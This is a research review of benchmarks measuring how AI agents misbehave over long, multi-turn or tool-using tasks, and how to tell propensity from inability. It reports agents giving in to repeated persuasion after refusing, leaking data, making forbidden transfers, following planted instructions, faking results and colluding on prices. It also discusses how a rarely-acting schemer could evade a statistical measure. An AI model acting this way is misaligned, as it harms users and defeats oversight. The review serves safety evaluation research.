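*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as agents in simulated workplaces, with a second language model playing the user. In one scenario, the user starts with a legitimate request to summarize a finance report and later asks the agent to send it to someone outside the company. If the agent refuses, the user tries another approach, such as claiming that a manager has already approved sending it. The benchmark checks what the agent's tools did, so an agent that only says it has sent the report doesn't count as unsafe.

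For every model, the share of unsafe runs rose with the number of turns. A turn is one user message and the agent's response to it. The table compares the results for three models with what we would expect if every turn carried the same risk as the first. The full runs lasted 14.7 turns on average.

| Turns allowed | GPT-4o | Expected | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Expected | Mistral Large 3 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
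| 1 | 5% | | 12% | | 18% | |
| 4 | 11% | 19% | 24% | 40% | 35% | 55% |
| 8 | 17% | 34% | 33% | 64% | 47% | 80% |
| Full run | 22% | 53% | 41% | 85% | 58% | 95% |

The rates rise much more slowly than they would if the risk per turn were constant. GPT-4o's average risk per turn falls from 5% in the first turn to about 2% in turns two to eight and 1% after that. More turns therefore expose more unsafe behavior, but these totals don't show agents becoming more willing to act unsafely as a conversation goes on.

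One likely reason for the slow rise is frailty, meaning that some combinations of scenario and attack are much riskier than others. Asif and colleagues ran each combination up to ten times. GPT-4o acted unsafely in 23% of combinations on a single run and in 51% at least once in ten runs. If every combination carried the same 23% risk per run, the ten-run figure would be 93%. GPT-4o never acted unsafely in the other 49% of combinations, so extra turns in those conversations probably add little risk.

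The short runs may also differ from the opening turns of the long ones. The simulated user's instructions include the maximum number of turns and a schedule that leads from harmless requests to the harmful one. With only one turn, the user may have to make the harmful request immediately. The table would then compare fast attacks with slow ones and couldn't show how risk changes within a run.

A separate result supports this explanation. According to the table, half of GPT-4o's unsafe runs become unsafe by turn four, and the share is similar across all 13 models combined. But when Asif and colleagues followed 16 unsafe runs turn by turn, none became unsafe in the first four turns. Half had become unsafe by turn 11, and the last did at turn 19. If half of all failures came in the first four turns, a random sample of 16 would include none of these early failures only about once in 65,000 tries.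 Either the 16 runs are unrepresentative, or the harmful request comes later when the user has more time. In the second case, the hazard starts near zero and rises when the user makes that request, so its rise reflects the user's timing rather than the agent.

### How much the user contributes

Another experiment in *BLINDSPOT* shows how much of the increase depends on the user's tactics by comparing the normal user with one that can't see the agent's replies and so can't adapt to them. A one-turn run can serve as a common starting point because neither user has any replies to adapt to.

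| Model | One turn | Full run, user can't adapt | Full run, user adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 25% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 37% | 58% |

For all three models, adaptation accounts for at least half of the increase. The full runs have the same turn limit in both cases, so the number of turns can't explain the difference between the last two columns. The difference also doesn't show that the agent's propensity changed, because an adaptive user makes more persuasive requests, which would raise the rate even for an agent with a fixed tendency to give in to good arguments.

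Asif and colleagues report the effect of adaptation as a ratio, which ranges from 1.6 for Mistral Large 3 to 4.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. This makes the weakest models look least affected. In log-odds, however, adaptation adds 0.7 to 1.0 for 12 of the 13 models. It adds 1.4 for Opus 4.6, but that model's starting rate is only 1%, so rounding alone could account for much of the difference.

The effect of more turns is almost as uniform across models. Going from one turn to a full run adds between 1.6 and 2.2 to the log-odds for each of the 11 models with a one-turn rate above zero. That is 0.4 to 0.6 per doubling of turns, compared with at least 0.69 if the risk per turn were constant. This is the best evidence so far for a common scale on which a longer interaction has the same effect on every agent. The earlier evidence from agents with and without tools was against such a scale.

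The same paper also measures what happens after an initial refusal. GPT-4o first refused in 57% of the adversarial runs, but in about a quarter of these it later carried out the forbidden action. For Mistral Large 3, 60% of initial refusals failed. Repeated requests alone could produce these failures, even if the agent doesn't become more likely to give in over time. If the user repeats a request five times and the agent has a 6% chance of giving in each time, 27% of refusals will eventually fail.

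These figures also contradict each other. Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly refused and then acted unsafely in 6% of adversarial runs, yet it acted unsafely in only 4% of adversarial runs overall. The figures for the three GPT-5.6 models have the same problem. Either the two sets of figures come from different runs, or some of them are wrong. Errors of this size wouldn't erase the differences between weak and strong models, but they could change the exact slopes for the strongest models.

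### From four turns to ten

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* also used an adversarial user, but it ran the same 180 scenarios twice, once with a limit of four turns and once with a limit of ten, using the same agent for both runs of each scenario. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% (78 runs) to 49.4% (89 runs).

| Kind of scenario | Scenarios | Unsafe, 4 turns | Unsafe, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
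| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| The other 14 kinds | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% |

Six of the 11 additional unsafe runs were in the first category, where small errors build up during a task and the agent skips the final check that would catch them. It makes sense that extra turns would matter most there. The researchers had also expected length to affect objective drift, in which an agent gradually replaces the user's goal with another, but drift didn't change.

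These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the labels. A language model judged which runs were unsafe, and individual human annotators agreed with it in 78% of comparisons on another sample. The increase of six in the first category would have a p-value of 0.03 if none of its scenarios became safe with more turns, and a higher one otherwise.

If the risk per turn were constant and 43% of runs became unsafe within four turns, 76% would become unsafe within ten. The actual increase implies a risk of about 13% per turn in the first four turns and only 2% per turn in the next six. Runs that ended before reaching the turn limit may explain part of this drop, and frailty probably contributes too.

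Neither of these studies can separate exposure from a change in propensity, because the user makes another attempt in each extra turn. An experiment could separate them by having the user make the same request in the same words early in some conversations and late in others, with only harmless requests before it. A higher rate of unsafe actions for the late request would then show that conversation length itself had an effect.

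### Safe steps that add up to harm

Agents also act unsafely when nobody is trying to trick them. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 356 tasks with real tools, including a web browser, a command line and a messaging program. Some tasks involved a malicious user, colleague or customer, and others had only a user with an ordinary request. In the second group, the models acted unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks in which they reached the risky point. For instance, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code, where anyone reading the code could see it.

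Openly malicious requests can even lead to unsafe actions less often than ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 30% of tasks with a malicious user but in 86% of those with an ordinary request, probably because the malicious requests triggered its training to refuse. A high unsafe rate therefore doesn't require an adversarial user, although *BLINDSPOT* shows that such a user can make the rate climb with the number of turns.

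Vijayvargiya and colleagues also report that individually safe steps combined into unsafe outcomes over long interactions. They give no rate per step, but a simple model shows how this could affect the way harm changes with run length. Suppose an agent puts a salary file in a shared folder at one step and gives everyone access to that folder at another. Each action may be fine alone, but together they leak the salaries. If each action has a 1% chance of occurring at any step, both will occur in 0.9% of 10-step runs, 3.3% of 20-step runs and 11% of 40-step runs.

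In this example, doubling the length of a short run nearly quadruples the rate, whereas a constant risk per step would only double it. The agent is as careful in long runs as in short ones, but the rate climbs steeply because the number of possible pairs of steps grows with the square of the run's length. A steep rise in misbehavior is therefore weak evidence that the agent's propensity to misbehave is changing, unless researchers know whether one action was enough to cause the harm.

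There is some evidence that combinations matter in practice. Asif and colleagues compared their normal environment, in which actions have lasting effects, with a text-only version in which they don't. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 22% in the normal version and 15% in the text-only one, and every other model's rate was also higher in the normal version. When actions have lasting effects, an earlier action can make a later one unsafe, which creates new ways to do harm even if the agent's propensity stays the same.

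### Reaching the risky point

An agent can act unsafely at a risky point in a task only if it is capable enough to get there. In *OpenAgentSafety*, 35% to 49% of tasks, depending on the model, ended before the agent reached that point, usually because it couldn't log in to a website or misused a tool. In one task, the agent had to download a file before anyone would try to persuade it to change the contents.

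Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore calculate unsafe rates only for the tasks in which the agent reached the risky point. This removes one kind of exposure, and it makes a difference to the ranking of models:

| Model | Reached the risky point | Unsafe when it did | Unsafe in all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 53% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 63% | 32% |

GPT-5 behaved more safely when it had the chance to do harm, but it had that chance more often, so its overall unsafe rate was slightly higher. Similarly, if a single agent often gets stuck early in long tasks, its unsafe rate per run could fall with task length even as it behaves less safely when it does get the chance to do harm.

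The calculation depends on knowing which runs reached the risky point, and the language model that judged the runs was poor at this. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs, it classed 42% as ending too early, while human raters classed 21% that way. The raters found unsafe behavior in 72% of the sample, and the judge found it in 36%. The unsafe rates in the table are therefore probably too low, and the error may differ between models.

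### Finding the step where a run became unsafe

To estimate a hazard rate, researchers need to know at which step each run first became unsafe. This can be hard to decide even with a complete record. In a scenario from *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, an agent reviewing a building permit checked the source records and learned that a fire inspection was still pending. In the second turn it wrote a summary that reported no problem, and in the third it gave the permit final approval. The published analysis treats the approval as the first unsafe step, but the false summary could equally count as the first violation.

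*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can find such steps. It contains 596 records of agent runs, which average 24 steps and involve no attackers. In one, an agent looks up the addresses of several hotels. The last lookup fails, but the agent makes up the missing address and reports that it found them all.

The models were fairly good at recognizing that a run was unsafe but much worse at finding the step responsible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 80 for classifying whole runs, where 100 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. It scored 59 for locating the risky steps, even though any answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. Trained human evaluators scored 91 and 90 on the same two tasks. The models also did worse when they saw only the part of a run up to the first risky action, with a best score of 64. This suggests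 that they often rely on later events to recognize an earlier mistake.

An error of three steps in locating a violation matters little if it occurs at step 200, but it could make a hazard at step 2 appear to be at step 5. If researchers use a language model to label the steps, such errors may make a spike in risk at one point in the run look like a gradual rise.

The benchmark can't show where unsafe steps naturally occur, because their positions reflect how Wang and colleagues built it. For most of the unsafe runs, they had a language model insert mistakes at one to three places in a safe run. Researchers can still use the benchmark to check a labeling method before using that method to estimate hazards in real runs.

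### Access to a harmful tool

More tools can raise the unsafe rate simply by making more kinds of harm possible. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) studied this in a simulated bank with two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The bank's rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a larger amount into several transfers. The models received the same requests with and without a tool for making transfers.

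Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. With it, Llama made or attempted a forbidden transfer in a large share of runs:

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Describes the transfer ambiguously | 85% | 76% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% |

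Part of the tool's effect comes from opportunity, because an agent that can't transfer money can't make a forbidden transfer. But Llama could have endorsed the transfer in text and didn't, so its text responses were a poor predictor of its actions. The study used no adversarial user, although some requests included false claims of authority or urgency. Emergencies lowered Llama's rate of unsafe actions, whereas pressure made agents more likely to choose harmful tools in *PropensityBench*.

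The paper's most striking result is probably an artifact. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama reportedly attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases but completed one in only 41%. Yu and colleagues measured attempts in a version of the bank that blocked forbidden transfers, and measured completed transfers in a version that allowed them. They conclude that safeguards were hiding about half of the violations, but nearly every attempt in the second version should have succeeded because nothing blocked it.

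The factor of exactly two may instead exist only because half of the runs made completion impossible. Each version had 50 runs, and the paper gives a total of 100 for this comparison. If Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 41 runs of each version, 82 of the 100 runs would contain an attempt and 41 would contain a completed violation. Counting blocked attempts is still sensible when estimating propensity, since a safeguard changes the outcome and not what the agent tried to do.

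Comparing the table's rows better separates exposure from propensity. Every request gave the agent the same basic opportunity to break the transfer rules, but Llama broke them more often when it had to do arithmetic first (82%, compared with 63%), and Mistral's rate rose from 0% to 57%. More opportunities can't easily explain these increases. However, an agent that gets the arithmetic wrong may not realize that the transfer exceeds the limit, so the increases could come from mistakes rather than a greater propensity to break the rules. We also can't use this comparison to learn about long runs, because the requests with arithmetic weren't meaningfully longer than the others.

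Other evidence on tools is less controlled. In *OpenAgentSafety*, tasks with a web browser had unsafe rates of 59% to 75%, compared with 45% to 70% for tasks with a messaging program. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that long web pages and login problems distract agents from the risks. But the tasks also differed in other ways, so the browser may not be the cause. In *BLINDSPOT*, attacks that combined several tool actions succeeded most often against every model. Against GPT-4o, they succeeded in 28% of runs, compared with 18% for attacks that exploited false or outdated permissions. The attacks and scenarios both differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more tools.

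### More steps before a single answer

Agents run inside a scaffold, the software that controls when the language model is called and what input it gets. A more elaborate scaffold adds steps to a run even when the task stays the same. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared four setups with six models, on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals. The study scored 60,112 answers.

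| Setup | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Direct question to the model | 75.9% |
| Loop of reasoning and tool use | 75.1% |
| Second copy of the model criticizes the first answer | 75.0% |
| Question split into parts, then answers combined | 68.6% |

This design holds exposure constant because each question gets one scored answer, no matter how many times the scaffold calls the model. The first three setups have nearly identical results, which suggests that extra steps before an answer have little effect on average safety. The rate drops only in the last setup, rather than declining gradually as the setups get more complex.

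That drop is partly a product of the test format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it passed parts of a question to separate calls of the model. The final call included the options again but relied on answers written without them. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing the same questions from multiple-choice to open-ended moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, with some of this due to different scoring methods. The largest loss was in truthfulness, where the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. The refusal benchmark, which was not multiple-choice, improved. Giving a wrong factual answer after losing the options is different from becoming more willing to misbehave.

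The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, splitting the question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A misbehavior model that assumes the same scaffold effect for all agents would therefore be badly wrong for both.

We can infer little from the flat results about giving agents wider access. The tools in the reasoning loop were a calculator, a text search of the question and a scratchpad, and agents used them in only about a quarter of the runs with available records. None of these tools could send a file or move money. In the simulated bank, a single tool made a serious violation possible, and Llama often committed one or tried to. Since a count of all tools or model calls would not distinguish these cases, counting only the tools that can cause harm would make more sense for predicting unsafe actions.

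## Telling misbehavior from inability and inconsistency

Suppose a coding agent falsely reports that every test passes in 5% of its runs on one-hour tasks and 20% of its runs on ten-hour tasks. The agent may be more willing to lie on long tasks, or it may get stuck more often and have more failures to hide. It may also lose track of which tests it ran, so some of the false reports are honest mistakes.

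Researchers can check the agent's ability by giving it the same tasks in a form that makes cheating impossible and counting how many it solves. They can check for random mistakes by repeating each task and seeing whether the false report recurs. If false reports also rise on tasks the agent can reliably solve, and the records show that it knew the true result, the most likely explanation is a greater willingness to lie.

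### Splitting errors into consistent and inconsistent parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, developed the best-known way to use repeated runs for this purpose. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by acting erratically. They gave each language model the same question at least 30 times, with a new random seed each time, and applied the bias–variance decomposition from statistics:

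$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average response and the right one. Variance is how widely the responses scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it is 0 if a model makes the same errors every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent part.

The calculation is simplest for SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software bugs and unit tests check the results. If an agent fails a test in a fraction $f$ of its runs, that test adds $f^2$ to the squared bias and $f(1-f)$ to the variance, which sum to $f$.

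Suppose two agents each work repeatedly on a project with ten tests, and both fail 20% of the tests on average. In every run, Agent A fails the same two tests, both of which involve leap years. Agent B has a 20% chance of failing each test in each run.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 80% |

For tests with only two outcomes, error-incoherence is the chance that a second run passes a test that the first run failed, so it uses the same information as the repeated runs that reveal frailty. A second attempt would often help agent B and never help agent A. But the table doesn't show why A fails. A may not know the leap-year rule, or it may be skipping the work because it expects nobody to check.

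Estimates of error-incoherence also depend on the number of runs, because a few runs understate how much an agent varies. B's true value is 80%, but the estimate would average about 53% with three runs per test and 77% with 30. Hägele and colleagues found that their estimates settled at around 30 runs.

### Longer reasoning and more actions

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, though not every model on every benchmark. They sorted questions by how long a model reasoned on average, or by how many actions an agent took. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model family. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions, most steeply for o3-mini, which had the lowest error-incoherence on short tasks.

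On SWE-bench, agents also tended to fail more tests when they took more actions. More failures alone would not raise error-incoherence, because if every test's failure rate doubled, the squared bias would quadruple and the variance's share of the error would fall. The additional failures must therefore have been mostly ones that a second run might avoid.

The results on safety questions are weaker. These questions test what a model says it would do, for example if someone planned to disconnect it, rather than what an agent does with tools. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in several sets of multiple-choice questions, but the published graphs leave out sets without a noticeable trend. In a version without answer options, there was no defined right answer from which to measure bias, so Hägele and colleagues converted the answers into numerical vectors and measured the spread of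 those vectors, which mostly grew with reasoning length. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample, but the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance.

Models also reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain these trends. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. They found the same pattern when they split SWE-bench runs by the number of actions.

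This comparison removes differences between questions, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning makes a model inconsistent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. That effect would come from the question, whichever model answered it. Inconsistency could also cause longer reasoning, because a model that can't decide between two answers may keep reasoning longer. Reasoning length, like the number of steps an agent takes, is partly a result of how the run went.

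Another result in *The Hot Mess of AI* supports this doubt. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets models reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget helps models notice and correct their errors. Allowing a model to reason for longer has nearly the opposite effect from longer reasoning that arises during a run.

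### Larger models

The effect of model size is mixed. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than smaller ones' on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. It rose more clearly when Hägele and colleagues trained small models on an artificial task, imitating a program that searches for the minimum of a function, because larger models reduced bias faster than variance. They also cite a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models, some by intelligence and others by coherence. The ones ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

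The paper's abstract emphasized the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved with size. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the overall result depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He agreed that the relation between size and coherence is complex but called the effect of task length extremely robust. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, a description that fits their results better.

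The two also disagreed about what bias means. RobertM argued that the small models in the artificial task were consistently wrong because they couldn't follow the search program, so their errors weren't evidence about their propensities. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a lack of ability could itself cause a propensity, and asked whether RobertM meant intention. RobertM is right if a propensity requires a choice, because a model that can't follow the program has no choice about being wrong. Consistent errors are evidence of misalignment only if the model was able to avoid them.

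Some of the dispute came from the word "incoherence", which ordinarily suggests muddled thinking. Another of the paper's authors, replying to RobertM, proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

### What a larger share of variance leaves open

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while consistent errors become more common. Suppose an agent's error is 0.05 on short tasks, with 0.04 from squared bias and 0.01 from variance, and 0.40 on long tasks, with 0.20 from each. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, but squared bias, which measures consistent error, also grows fivefold. Similarly, on GPQA, both bias and variance increased with reasoning length, and variance increased faster.

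Applying the method directly to misbehavior creates a further problem, because rare misbehavior on any single task always counts as inconsistent. Suppose an agent cheats in a share $m$ of its runs on a task, and the correct share is zero. The squared bias is then $m^2$, the variance is $m(1-m)$ and error-incoherence is $1-m$. An agent that cheats in 2% of its runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 98%, even if it cheated deliberately every time.

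This weakens one of Sohl-Dickstein's replies. RobertM complained that the paper ignores deceptive schemers, AI systems that hide their real aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want. That is true of a schemer that acts on its aims in every run, or in every run of certain tasks. But a schemer that acts in only a few runs of each task would look like an erratic agent.

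They also disagreed about whether inconsistent errors are reassuring. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein considered this a much better position, because the bad behavior would be less likely to serve the same goal across copies of the model and over time. This is a good argument about plans that need many consistent steps, but it is much less reassuring about harm that takes a single step, such as leaking a customer's data.

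The choice of benchmarks also limits what we can learn from the results about reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues write that training a model towards the wrong objective can cause bias, and they worry that this kind of bias would dominate as models improve. They believe it played no meaningful part in the tasks they used. An agent that learned in training to satisfy tests by any means might therefore make much more consistent errors than the models they tested.

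Inconsistent errors can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that an agent may lose track of a rule it read early in the run, fail to look for information about a danger, or understand the situation and do the wrong thing anyway. To tell these apart, the post proposes repeating the rule just before the risky decision, or giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information. If the agent still fails after both changes, the post attributes the failure to the agent's values. It predicts that lost context will account for most of the inconsistency, but has no data yet.

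The proposed test is easy to run and worth trying, but a reminder could also deter an agent that remembered the rule. All five models that Roth and colleagues tested cheated less when told to follow the rules. Some of the failures that a reminder prevents would therefore be deliberate misbehavior, and the test would misclassify them as memory failures.

### Finding out what the user wants

Comparing many models is another way to separate ability from tendency. If misbehavior were only a by-product of weak ability, a model's capability score would predict it. Petrova and Burden found a general component of good behavior that overlapped with general capability, but three recent studies of narrower behaviors found a weaker connection or none.

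Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, studied how well models work out what a user wants from a vague request, which they call task alignment. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models decisions in which the agent can't see everything that matters, in this case the user's real goal. A simulated user starts with a request such as needing something to keep a child busy, and reveals more in response to the model's messages. The model decides when to stop talking and start the task. After each turn, it also ranks 15 candidate tasks in a separate conversation, so the ranking doesn't leak information into the main one.

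The main score depends on the right task's place in the final ranking, from 1 for first to 0 for last. In the shopping version, all 14 models were about equally capable, scoring between 81% and 88% when they were told exactly what the user wanted, but their task-alignment scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81.

Capability varied more in the other two settings. It explained 43% of the differences in task alignment between models on professional work and 50% on command-line tasks. A component unrelated to capability explained another 39% in both, though the evidence for it is reasonably good on command-line tasks (p = 0.017) and borderline on professional work (p = 0.055). After removing the effect of capability, Dai and colleagues also found that models ranked similarly across the three settings, with an agreement of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

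Part of the 39% could come from how capability was measured. The capability scores for these two settings came from a public leaderboard, but the conversations ran with the models' reasoning turned off or at its lowest level. If the leaderboard used different reasoning settings, a model that benefits a lot from reasoning would seem to have poor task alignment for its capability.

A behavior that is unrelated to measured capability may still reflect a different skill. When models read conversations that human assistants had held with the simulated user, their median accuracy at picking the right task rose from 25% to 49.5%. They could interpret good answers but were poor at asking the questions that produce them. When a model chooses to start work looks more like a propensity, because it is free to ask another question. GPT-5.4 typically started after one or two turns in all three settings,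 while the small Qwen3.5-9B started after six to nine.

### Doing more than the user asked

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, came closer to separating propensity from capability in agents. In each of 89 command-line tasks, they moved a necessary piece of information from the user's request to a place where the agent would probably find it, such as a code comment. Next to it, they added an irrelevant instruction, such as one to create a marker file. The agent should use the information and ignore the instruction.

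The alignment score is cue utilization multiplied by distraction resistance. Cue utilization is the share of runs in which an agent solved the task after seeing the necessary information, counting only tasks that the same agent could solve when given the full request. Distraction resistance is the share of runs in which the agent saw the irrelevant instruction and didn't carry it out.

| Agent | Original tasks solved | Cue utilization | Distraction resistance | Alignment score |
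|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved nearly the same share of the original tasks, but GPT-5.5 carried out almost three-quarters of the irrelevant instructions it saw and Opus 4.7 only 6%. Across all ten agents, tasks solved has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with cue utilization and about −0.2 with distraction resistance. Cue utilization is therefore close to a capability, and distraction resistance is close to a propensity. The alignment score multiplies the two, but they are more useful as separate measures.

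The irrelevant instructions were harmless, and no user had forbidden the agents to follow them. Following them is over-compliance, but many people wouldn't call it misbehavior. It still shows why a propensity can need both an upper and a lower limit. When Mavali and colleagues tried six defenses against unwanted instructions, reducing over-compliance often also made agents ignore information they needed.

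Counting only tasks that an agent can solve with the full request is a good but imperfect way to control for ability. An agent that solves a task in half of its runs may pass this filter and then fail the altered version by chance. Running the original task several times would give a better estimate of the agent's ability.

### False claims and collusion in a simulated market

In the third study, *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined more clearly harmful conduct. They analyzed 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, and classed 12.6% as misaligned for containing false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to fix prices. For 12 models, they compared each model's misalignment rate with its profit when it ran a business without competitors. The rank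 correlation was −0.07.

With so few models, this result is compatible with any correlation from about −0.6 to about 0.5. It rules out a very strong relation between capability and misaligned emails but not a moderate one. Some models also sent as few as 21 emails, so their individual rates are unreliable.

The misaligned emails also seem to mix dishonesty with error. About 65% were false factual claims, often about past payments or deliveries. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 of these false claims and confirmed intent to deceive in none of them. They confirmed intent in 33 of the other 87 misaligned emails with summaries, mostly cases of collusion. The summaries can omit an agent's real reasons, so these counts are minimums.

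Agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments against a bank ledger, and in 73% of cases they had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. Carelessness and dishonesty therefore remain possible explanations, but a lack of information doesn't. Li and colleagues also found that agents kept 57% of their promises to transfer money or goods when the promises were in misaligned emails, compared with 32% in neutral emails. Agents were evidently able to do what they promised, but this doesn't help much in judging whether their false statements about the past were lies.

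Because of this mixture, a flat overall rate could hide two opposite trends. More capable models might make fewer careless errors but deliberately try to collude more often. The misaligned emails from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were mostly explicit proposals to collude, which is weak evidence of this pattern. Separate rates for false claims and collusion would be a fairer test of whether capability matters.

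An agent's circumstances predicted misaligned emails better than its capability did. The odds of an agent sending one were about 1.6 times higher when it was low on stock, and about 1.6 times higher when it had recently received a misaligned email from the same competitor. The odds fell by about 10% with each simulated month, even when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself. More time in operation therefore doesn't always make agents behave worse.

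### Modeling ability and propensity together

These results support a model with separate traits for capability and propensity, like the earlier formula that added a capability shortfall to the log-odds of misbehavior. If researchers also know how often an agent could have succeeded honestly, they can write the misbehavior rate of agent $i$ on task $j$ as

$$m_{ij} = s_{ij}\,u_{ij} + (1-s_{ij})\,v_{ij}.$$

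Here $s_{ij}$ is the chance that the agent can complete the task honestly, $u_{ij}$ is its misbehavior rate when it can, and $v_{ij}$ is its misbehavior rate when it can't. $s_{ij}$ depends on the agent's capability, while $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ depend on its propensity to misbehave.

In the earlier example, the agent fakes results in half of the tasks it can't solve, so $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 50%. Its misbehavior rate rises from 5% to 30% as $s$ falls from 90% on short tasks to 40% on long ones. If researchers instead observed a rate of 45% on the long tasks, and $u$ were still 0, $v$ would have to be 75% there. The agent would be more likely to misbehave when stuck on a long task than when stuck on a short one.

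Researchers can't estimate $s$ from runs in which an agent cheats, a problem METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol. They could instead estimate it from a second version of each task, with the ways to cheat removed. Thaman's experiment suggests that this is practical, since blocking most of the cheating hardly changed how many tasks agents solved. Results from the second versions would also help researchers interpret the SpecBench gap between visible and hidden tests, which includes both cheating and unfinished work.

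Researchers also need to run each version repeatedly. Repeated runs of the version without ways to cheat show whether the agent can complete a task reliably or only sometimes, while repeated runs of the normal version show whether misbehavior recurs on the same tasks. To tell a lie from a mistake, researchers have to record what the agent had seen before it made a false claim, as Li and colleagues did with the bank ledger.

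With 50 tasks, two versions of each and ten runs per version, a study would need 1,000 runs per agent. If the agent misbehaved in 2% of the 500 normal runs, the study would have only about ten cases to divide between tasks the agent could and couldn't complete. That is enough to detect a very large change in propensity but not to fit a curve. Comparing agents would also require more models, because samples of 10 to 14, like those in the three studies above, leave the correlation between capability and propensity very uncertain.

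## Predicting misbehavior on harder, unseen tasks

A developer who has measured misbehavior on coding tasks of up to four hours may want to predict it on other tasks. Predicting it for another two-hour bug fix stays within the range of the data. Predicting it for two hours of bookkeeping requires assuming that length affects misbehavior the same way in both kinds of work. For a month-long coding project, the developer has to assume that the relationship between length and misbehavior holds far beyond the longest task measured. Researchers have tested all three kinds of prediction to some extent, but mostly for success rather than misbehavior.

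### Three curves through the same data

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of one-hour tasks and 10% of four-hour tasks. A logistic curve fits both figures if each doubling of task length adds 0.37 to the log-odds of misbehavior. A Weibull curve fits them with a shape parameter of 0.52. The earlier formula also fits as a switch model, with a misbehavior rate of 2% on tasks the agent can complete honestly and 40% on tasks it can't, if the chance of honest success is 92% at one hour and 79% at four hours. The switch model assumes that the log-odds of honest success keep falling by the same amount with each doubling.

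| Model | 1 hour | 4 hours | 32 hours | 256 hours | 1,024 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5% | 10% | 25% | 51% | 69% |
| Weibull | 5% | 10% | 27% | 60% | 85% |
| Switch | 5% | 10% | 25% | 36% | 39% |

The predictions for 32-hour tasks are so similar that researchers would need thousands of runs to tell them apart. For 1,024-hour tasks, about half a year of full-time work, the predictions range from 39% to 85%. The switch model can't go above 40%, because the agent can already do almost none of these tasks honestly. The other two curves eventually approach 100%, and nothing in the data favors either assumption.

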